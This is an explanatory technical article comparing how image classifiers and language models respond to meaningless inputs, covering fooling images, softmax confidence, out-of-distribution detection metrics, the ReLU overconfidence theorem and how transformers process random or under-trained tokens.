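# Confident responses to meaningless inputs: language models compared with image classifiers, and whether such inputs can be detected

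## What counts as a meaningless input, and what confidence means

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "starfish" or "baseball". A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Both return an output for any input in the right format, even if it is meaningless. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes pictures that people could not recognise but that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Whether language models do something comparable with meaningless text depends on what "meaningless" and "confidence" mean for text, since neither term can be applied to text exactly as it is to images.

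### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. This method repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text according to fixed rules, which an algorithm has worked out beforehand from a sample of text (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). The resulting vocabulary is finite, with 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 256,000 for Google's first Gemma models.

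Each token has its own row in a large table of numbers. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 4,096 in the open model Mistral 7B. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes in information from the tokens that came before. The vector that the network holds for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. From the last token's hidden state at the top of the stack, the network computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

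pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then picks the next token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. An image classifier also converts logits into probabilities as its last step, with one logit per category.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Multiplying every logit by 5 instead gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises the first token's probability to 0.993. Softmax probabilities therefore reflect how strongly the evidence favours one option over the others, but not the overall level of the evidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural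 Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out that the exponential grows so fast that small additions to the logits can change the output substantially, and that networks rarely spread their probability evenly, even on unfamiliar inputs.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, show how this loss of information affects language models. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a US president, the most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also have been correct. A low top probability can mean either that the model lacks the answer or that there are many good answers, and the probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two. Ma and colleagues propose reading the level of the logits before softmax removes it, on the theory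 that training raises the logits in situations that came up often in the training data. But the standard training loss does not change when every logit rises by the same amount, so any link between level and familiarity has to come from how training happens to move the weights.

Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is. Low entropy means high confidence. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and in GPT-2 it would reach 10.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) if all 50,257 tokens were equally likely. The probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of about 0.83 nats, and the sharpened version has about 0.04. Since entropy depends only on the probabilities, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it.

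### How text can lie off a manifold

A distribution gives a probability to every possible input. Researchers treat training data as draws from a distribution and commonly assume that later inputs will come from the same one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would almost never produce, so it breaks this assumption. The term covers nonsense but also many meaningful inputs, such as a well-drafted legal contract given to a classifier trained only on film reviews.

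A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does to someone standing on it. That surface has two dimensions although it sits in three-dimensional space. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lies on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold's number of dimensions is called the data's intrinsic dimension. For example, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a point with almost 200,000 coordinates. Nearly every setting of those coordinates looks like static, but small changes of light or camera angle lead smoothly from one photograph to another. An off-manifold input lies outside the thin region that contains natural images or texts.

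The idea of a manifold fits text less well, because tokens are discrete and no string lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The meaning of "off the manifold" depends on which part of the model one examines.

For strings, being off the data manifold is a metaphor for being rare. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and people would write only a tiny fraction of them. Information theory's typical set is a more exact concept and doesn't require a smooth surface. It is a comparatively small collection of sequences that together make up nearly all of a random source's output. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept to prompts sent to language models.

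Embeddings are points in a continuous space, so one can test the manifold hypothesis on them directly. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) did this for four open models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They drew a ball around each token's embedding and counted how many other tokens fell inside as the ball grew. On a smooth manifold without sharp bends, the count grows as a power of the radius, so plotting it on logarithmic axes gives a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. The test rejected the hypothesis at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma 7B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 54 in Pythia 6.9B. That is only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could only begin a word. A manifold with very sharp bends could also fail the test. Robinson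 and colleagues predict unstable responses to prompts with these tokens, but they did not test this.

A more basic reason token embeddings cannot settle the matter is that every token in gibberish comes from the vocabulary, so its embedding is one of the points in the cloud. The sequence is odd, but this can only show up once the layers have begun to combine the tokens.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) took 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens each and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the cloud that each passage's hidden states form at every layer. The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak was higher when they shuffled the tokens. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling lowers the dimension, but they built their cloud from the last token of each of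 many prompts. So a claim that some text is "far from the manifold" inside a model means little without a specified layer and cloud of reference points. Salehi and colleagues note a similar problem with images, where two pictures can be close in their pixels but far apart in a network's internal representation.

### Four kinds of meaningless input

Scrambled text is real text with its words in the wrong order. For example, "Name two ways to aerate soil" might become "soil ways name aerate to two". The words are all still there, and they give a good hint of the topic. When Viswanathan and colleagues fully shuffled passages, BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, fell from 1.00 to 0.03, but BERTScore, which is meant to capture similarity of meaning, fell only to 0.76.

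Random tokens have no source text. Drawing them from the vocabulary might give something like "umbrella]; кот ithmetic Tuesday ≥ 47". In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts in a related way. They drew a random vector, converted it into one point in embedding space for each position in the prompt, and took the token nearest to each point. The resulting prompts were short strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request.

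Optimised nonsense is unreadable text found by searching for input that makes a model give a particular response. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started from ordinary prompts and used an algorithm that swaps tokens to make the model's original answers as probable as possible. For "Name two ways to aerate soil." the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". The model's own responses guided the choice of every token, although the result looks like a random string with a few of the original words left in.

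The last kind is tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training text. Unlike the other inputs, they can occur in a grammatical sentence. They exist because developers usually build the tokeniser separately, on different data. A string that is common in the tokeniser's data gets its own token, but if the string is missing from the model's training text, training never gives that token a useful embedding. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J 6B and Phi-2, two models that reuse GPT-2's tokeniser. Across the models they tested, such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. They call a token "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that it never occurred in training, and "under-trained" otherwise. These "glitch tokens" are still a research problem, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) is an attempt to repair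 them in finished models by splitting the text differently.

These categories can overlap. One of the prompts that Eshra and colleagues used contained the fragment "ForCanBeConverted", which Land and Bartolo had already listed as an under-trained token in Llama 3. Random nonsense can also be partly optimised. Eshra and colleagues began with random draws, but then kept the prompts that led to the longest or most repetitive responses and sampled more like them, which is a mild form of search. This affects what one can conclude, because random prompts show how a model usually responds to gibberish, while a search shows the worst or strangest responses it can find.

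Fluent questions that a model cannot answer differ from meaningless inputs. A question about the ultimate fate of the universe, or the birthday of an obscure private citizen, is normal text, so a detector for strange text should not be expected to flag it. A model that invents an answer to such a question is "hallucinating", and the fault is in its knowledge of the subject. A method that catches this kind of error may not detect gibberish.

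### Three things called confidence

The most literal kind of confidence in a language model is the probability that softmax assigns to the most likely next token. This probability can be low when the model has plenty of good answers, as in the example of the presidents. It can also be high for trivial reasons, as when "been" is almost certain to follow "has" in a stock phrase.

The probability of a label is closer to what an image classifier reports. A text classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative applies a softmax to two logits, so the two probabilities must add up to 1 even if the "review" is noise. Researchers can also get label probabilities from a general language model by asking it to answer "A" or "B". *Inside-Out* (2025) does this with a softmax over only those two tokens. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary can mislead. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.0009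 and "B" 0.0001, rescaling to the two labels puts "A" at 90%, although the model was 99.9% likely to write neither. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes a related failure, in which rescaling four answer letters gave each of them exactly 25% and left no usable signal.

People also call a chatbot confident when it responds as though it understood the request. Confidence in this sense describes the response and doesn't correspond to any single number in the network. Eshra and colleagues tested models on unreadable strings. One model replied that the message seemed garbled and asked what the user needed, while another, Mistral 7B, invented both sides of a conversation about the history of the United States.

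A language model's behaviour doesn't always reflect the probabilities it assigns. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested models that had to pick out the grid a speaker was describing and could ask for clarification. Their requests for clarification corresponded poorly to their uncertainty, as the researchers measured it. A model may therefore answer gibberish fluently without assigning high probabilities to its words, or write "I don't understand" with near certainty. The finding about image classifiers concerns label probabilities, so text classifiers offer the most direct comparison. A chatbot has no label, so one has to examine its next-token probabilities and its behaviour separately.

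### How researchers score a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input an abnormality score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Papers commonly report two measures of how well detectors work.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three abnormal inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four normal ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The abnormal input scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability as a score, with low values counting as abnormal. This probability can be much too high and still be useful for ranking inputs. Their part-of-speech tagger, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*,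 gave its top label an average probability of 81% on tweets and 93% on blog posts. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper writing.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of normal inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal inputs. Ganguly and colleagues use this definition, as does *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018).

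Many papers on images define FPR@95 the other way round, as the share of abnormal inputs that the detector accepts when it keeps 95% of the normal ones. Examples include *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without saying so. The AUROC is the same whichever class counts as "positive", but the two versions of FPR@95 can differ greatly. If a detector scores 90% of abnormal inputs above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input, it has to flag all the normal inputs to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. Its FPR@95 is therefore 100%, compared with 10% under the reversed definition.

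## Why image classifiers can be certain about noise

The fooling images of 2014 came from an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues used a computer to generate pictures that an image classifier would label with high confidence. They had hoped that people would recognise the objects too. They used two classifiers. AlexNet, from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and was trained on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet dataset. LeNet, a much smaller network, classifies handwritten digits and was trained on the 60,000 images of the MNIST dataset.

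An evolutionary algorithm generated the pictures. For each category, it keeps the image that the classifier has given the highest probability so far. At each step, it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and runs it through the classifier. If the copy gets a higher probability for any category than that category's current image, it replaces that image. The algorithm needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and nothing in it rewards an image for looking like a real object.

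The first version of the search treated every pixel as a separate number and began with random noise. The second used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry, stripes and repeated shapes. People had already used this second method to breed recognisable pictures by hand on the website Picbreeder, so it could in principle have produced recognisable objects here too.

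LeNet was easy to fool with both versions. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99%, and the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of pixel noise, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was only 21.59%, although the search found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 categories. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is close to AlexNet's median confidence of 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly.

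### What the search exploited

Nguyen and colleagues argue that these results arise because a classifier only has to learn features that distinguish one category from the others, and can ignore much of the rest of an object's appearance. The image that AlexNet labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Different runs of the search found different patterns for the same category, so many different images could fool the same network.

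Many of the images also repeated one element many times. Removing some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. This suggests that AlexNet was adding up evidence from small and medium-sized features, regardless of whether they formed a plausible whole.

A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, but not p(x), the probability that an image like x would occur. Training determines the labels in the small region where real images lie, but the boundaries between categories extend through the rest of the input space. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region but far from every photograph of a starfish.

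If two networks learn the same distinguishing features, an image that fools one should often fool the other. Nguyen and colleagues tested pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For ImageNet, both networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the patterned images, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. About a fifth of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures. That is far more than chance would produce with 1,000 categories, so the networks share some features. However, much of the extreme confidence is specific to the network used in the search.

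Adding a "fooling image" category and training the classifier on examples of it did not work for digits. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle of searching and retraining until they had a fifteenth network. Fooling images then made up about a quarter of the training set, but new searches still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. For ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images to the new category. It had learned the style of the image generator, which might not help against other kinds of nonsense.

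### Tests on newer classifiers

Networks newer than AlexNet have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a widely used network from 2015) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer from 2020). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with the architecture that most language models use.

They also introduced a simpler search. It starts with a black image and changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, keeping the change only if the probability of the target category rises. The final images differed from plain black in only 1% to 4% of their pixels. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 categories. A "try" is one run of the classifier for a given category.

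| Classifier | Pixel noise, 8,000 tries | Pixel noise, 50,000 tries | A few pixels on black, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The first column uses the 2014 search budget, and AlexNet's result is close to the original 21.59%. With about six times as many tries, AlexNet's median rose to 99.9%, so it seemed resistant to pixel noise in 2014 largely because the search was short. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with pixel noise, but one transformer is too few to tell whether the architecture is the reason.

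Retraining helped less than it had for AlexNet in 2014. It protected ResNet-50 against pixel noise, lowering the median from 79.5% to 2.6%. But the few-pixels search, when allowed 150,000 tries, still reached medians of 97% or more on all three retrained networks. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, so the results are not directly comparable.

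*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts with a real photograph that the network labels correctly and alters it by at least a set distance while keeping the label. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, the images became coloured noise. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on the original photographs to 8% at the largest distance, though the 8% rests on only 12 judgements. The network kept the correct label every time, with a confidence of about 1.0. ResNet-152 did the same on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. These images were even more specific to one network than those of 2014. VGG-16, a second ImageNet network, kept the label for about 10% of them at a moderate distance and for none at the largest.

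Over the same period, classifiers have become much better at recognizing distorted photographs. According to *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of artificially distorted images, the best vision models now match or outperform people. But a distorted photograph still contains an object, so these results don't show how a model would respond to meaningless images chosen to raise its confidence.

Researchers have also targeted models that learn from captions instead of a fixed list of categories. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes a search for a single image that matches many different captions according to CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. The idea is that CLIP places real pictures and their captions somewhat apart in its internal space, so an off-manifold image (one unlike real pictures) might match the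 captions better than any real picture does.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

These experiments show that image classifiers can respond confidently to meaningless inputs, but not why such responses are so common. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that they are unavoidable for one large class of networks.

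A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, a network of ReLUs computes each logit as an affine function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The units switch on and off at flat boundaries, which divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Each logit has one affine function per region.

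Now take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there for good. From that point on, every logit changes at a constant rate. Let k be the category whose logit rises fastest. Its lead over another category l is then α·sₗ + cₗ, where sₗ is positive and cₗ is a constant, and softmax gives

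pₖ(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(−(α·sₗ + cₗ))),

where the sum runs over all the other categories. As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two categories have identical weights in a region, and it then covers almost every direction.

A one-dimensional example with two categories shows how quickly confidence can grow with distance from the training data. Suppose the gap between the two logits grows by 0.5 for every unit of distance from the origin. At distance 2 the gap is 1, and the top category gets a probability of 0.73. At distance 20 the gap is 10, and the probability is 0.99995. If all the training data lies within two units of the origin, the network is most confident where it has no data. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the problem farther out. With a divisor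 of 10, the probability reaches 0.99995 at distance 200.

Other designs don't behave this way. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, each centred on a training example:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Far from every training example, the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are too. Softmax then gives each of K categories a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also prove this and call for neural networks with the same guarantee.

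Hein and colleagues point out an important limit of the theorem: pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so nobody can scale an image outward forever. Scaling still works in practice. When they multiplied random noise by a growing factor, the median factor at which a standard network reached 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of these inputs had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers forced the values back into it, about 99% or more of the inputs still received over 95% confidence.

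### Why random noise usually lowers confidence

Ordinary noise usually gets lower probabilities than real images, so distance does not always produce confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a digit classifier, which assigned its top label an average probability of 91%. That is far too high for noise, but real digits tended to score even higher, and using this probability to separate digits from noise gave an AUROC of 0.90. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average probability on noise was 77% and the AUROC was 0.97.

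Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make if it ignored the input. For a classifier, that best guess gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common categories would get 10% each. They observed the drift across eight datasets, mostly of images but including one of Amazon reviews, and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

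Their explanation is that strange inputs produce smaller hidden states than familiar ones. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, a set of numbers that doesn't depend on the input. Training tunes the weights to the few directions in which the hidden states of familiar inputs lie. The hidden state of a strange input points partly in other directions, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller vector. This shrinking builds up from layer to layer, until the biases determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output from the biases alone, it was close to the best constant guess. They also proved a version of the shrinking effect for simplified ReLU networks.

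The drift can be used to make a classifier decline to answer when images are noisy. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a CIFAR-10 image: 1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The average reward for naming any given category across the training data is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5. As they added noise to the images, the predicted rewards for naming a category fell towards this average, and the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

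### How a search finds the exceptions

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that the theorem and the drift, which seem to contradict each other, are both correct but apply to different networks. Outputs can grow without limit in a network that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs and has no normalisation, whereas softmax keeps a classifier's outputs between 0 and 1. This resolves the apparent contradiction for networks that predict quantities. It is less helpful for classifiers, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues is about a softmax probability that approaches 1.

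The one-dimensional example suggests a better answer for classifiers, which is that confidence depends on how fast the logit gap grows in a given direction as well as on distance. Suppose the gap grows by 0.5 per unit in a direction the network responds to, but by only 0.01 per unit in a direction picked at random. At distance 20, the top probability is 0.99995 in the first direction and 0.55 in the second. The theorem holds in the second direction too, but the probability doesn't reach 0.99995 there until distance 1,000, and the limits on pixel values may stop an image long before that. Random noise mostly moves an image in directions that barely change the gap, whereas a search for high confidence follows the directions in which the gap grows fastest.

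The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found fit this picture. They used an MNIST classifier's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, to alter digits so that the network would misclassify them. The resulting hidden states were larger than those of normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the best constant guess. The researchers suggest that the optimisation had aligned the inputs with the network's weights. Another exception involved no optimisation of the inputs. A network that estimated ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. They speculate that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Random noise can therefore resemble a learned feature, although this seems to be less common.

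Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, also changes how a network responds to inputs far from its training data. It rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread, so a larger input doesn't simply produce larger values in later layers. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network within a fixed bound, however far the input lies from the data. But a bounded output can still be confident, since a logit gap of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995. Gupta and colleagues easily fooled ViT-B/16, which uses layer normalisation throughout.

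Hein and colleagues tested the same networks on random and optimised noise. They made random noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing new pixels at random, then smoothing the result. They optimised it by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the classifier's confidence as much as possible. The optimised images still looked like noise. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.95 on real test images, 0.83 on random noise and 1.00 on optimised noise. With confidence as the detection score, the AUROC was 0.83 for random noise but only 0.035 for optimised noise. A detector that flagged low-confidence images would therefore have rated almost all the optimised noise as more normal than real photographs.

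### Training a classifier to be unsure

Hein and colleagues also tried to correct the problem through training. Half of the images in each training batch were noise, and the network was trained to spread its probability evenly over the categories for these images. In a stronger version, which they call adversarial confidence enhanced training, they searched near each noise image for one that the network classified with high confidence, and trained on that image instead. The table shows the CIFAR-10 classifiers' average confidence, which would be 0.10 if they spread their probability evenly.

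| Input | Standard training | Training with random noise | Training with optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Optimised noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Training with random noise solved the problem for random noise but for almost no other inputs. Training with optimised noise solved it for both random and optimised noise, without making the classifier less accurate on real images. However, the test search was a longer run of the one used in training, with the same kind of noise and the same limit on pixel changes, so the result doesn't show that the network would resist patterned images or an unlimited search. Neither method lowered the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100, a dataset of real photographs in other categories.

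The theorem still applies to the retrained classifiers, because they are still ReLU networks. For CIFAR-10, the median factor by which random noise had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 after retraining. When the researchers forced the scaled values back into the valid range, 3.4% of the inputs kept a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.9% of inputs under standard training. The method was less effective for a classifier of house numbers in street photographs, where about half of the scaled inputs remained above 95%.

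## What a language model computes on random or untrained tokens

A language model receives tokens instead of pixels, and it rescales its hidden states many times before it produces probabilities. Both differences matter for Hein and colleagues' theorem that a ReLU classifier becomes certain about inputs far from its training data. We can see why by following a random string such as "umbrella]; кот ithmetic Tuesday" through a transformer, the architecture most language models use.

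### From tokens to a hidden state

The model first looks up the embedding of each token. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position to each embedding, while most newer models account for position in the attention step. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel. In each head, weight matrices turn every token's hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query *q* with the keys *k* of that token and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The output is the weighted average of the values *v*:

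outputₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, with aₜⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₜ·kⱼ / √dₕ)

Here *j* runs from the first token to the current one, and dₕ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the hidden state, and most models normalise the hidden state before each step.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even if no earlier token is relevant, as is usual in a random string. Many heads put the unneeded attention on the first token, whose value vector is small and so adds little to the head's output. Researchers call this an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

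| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One random token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Random tokens therefore leave this part of the model's behaviour mostly intact. Repeating a single token disrupts it far more, and Gu and colleagues prove why. If every token is the same, every value vector is the same, so their weighted average is that same vector whatever the weights. All positions then have identical hidden states, and the model's prediction after the fiftieth "cat" is the same as after the first. This doesn't happen in GPT-2 because its position vectors make the copies differ.

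In practice, software usually puts a start marker before the text, so the copies are not exactly equivalent. But *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2's first attention layer barely distinguishes 500 copies of a word from a single token at the start. The neurons that normally mark the start of a text also respond to the copies. According to the paper, this is why models stray from the task when a user asks them to repeat one word many times.

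### Why the logits have a limit

The theorem about ReLU networks requires an input that can be multiplied by ever larger numbers. A token such as "umbrella" can't be multiplied. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length inputs. Because this number is finite, the logits can't grow without limit.

Normalisation sets a more useful limit. Before the output layer, many current models apply RMS normalisation, which divides the last hidden state *x* by the typical size of its coordinates:

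RMSNorm(x) = x / √(ε + mean(x²))

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Multiplying *x* by ten also makes the denominator about ten times larger, so the result barely changes. Every normalised hidden state has a length of about √d, where *d* is its number of coordinates, so only its direction can vary. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that these states lie on a sphere, which the linear output layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. All the logits a model can produce lie on that ellipse, whether the input is sensible text or gibberish. This constraint is strict enough that Finlayson and colleagues could use it to identify which of several open models had produced a set of probabilities.

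The bound on the gap between two logits follows from the rule that a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths:

zᵢ − zⱼ ≤ √d · ‖γ ⊙ (wᵢ − wⱼ)‖

Here wᵢ is the row of output weights for token *i*, and γ is a list of learned factors that scale each coordinate separately (⊙). GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant, but these steps only shift the bound by a fixed amount. Anyone with the weights can compute the bound without running the model.

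The limit depends on the weights, however, and no single figure holds for all models. Ziomek and colleagues show that if one could choose freely among all the weights that fit the training data equally well, a network with layer normalisation could still produce outputs of any size. The guarantee in their theorem on layer normalisation therefore depends on how training selects the weights.

As with classifiers, a bound on the logits doesn't guarantee low confidence. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, one token gets a probability of 99% if its logit is 15.4 above all the others. GPT-2's normalised hidden state has a length of about 27.7, so the scaled difference between two rows of output weights needs a component of only 0.56 along that state to produce this gap. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that as models see more of an ordinary text, a distinct group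 of predictions appears with an entropy close to zero. The same output layer processes gibberish, so its geometry cannot prevent near-certainty there either.

Normalisation gives the model a way to lower its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a small set of "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons add to the hidden state in directions that the output weights almost ignore, so they barely affect the logits directly. But they make the hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks its other components.

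Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has length 3 and the ignored part has length 0. Normalisation scales the whole state to length 1, so the useful part also has length 1. If the neurons raise the ignored part to 4, the total length becomes 5, and normalisation shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 would become 6, 3 and 0, which keeps the tokens in the same order but lowers the top probability from 0.993 to 0.950. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in five families of models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2.

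### What a good predictor does with noise

A language model is trained to give high probability to the next token. Its loss on that token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave. If tokens are drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, no predictor can achieve an average loss below ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, and only a uniform prediction achieves that minimum.

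Language models learn from text, where even a strange passage is usually followed by a comma, a line break or a common word. When the context offers no useful clue, a model's best guess is therefore to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Kang and colleagues observed a similar drift towards a constant guess in classifiers. Stolfo and colleagues found evidence that Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, falls back on token frequencies when uncertain. In the 410-million-parameter model, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies. Some neurons in its last layer push the predictions directly towards or away from those frequencies. These experiments used ordinary text, so they don't show that predictions on random tokens match those frequencies.

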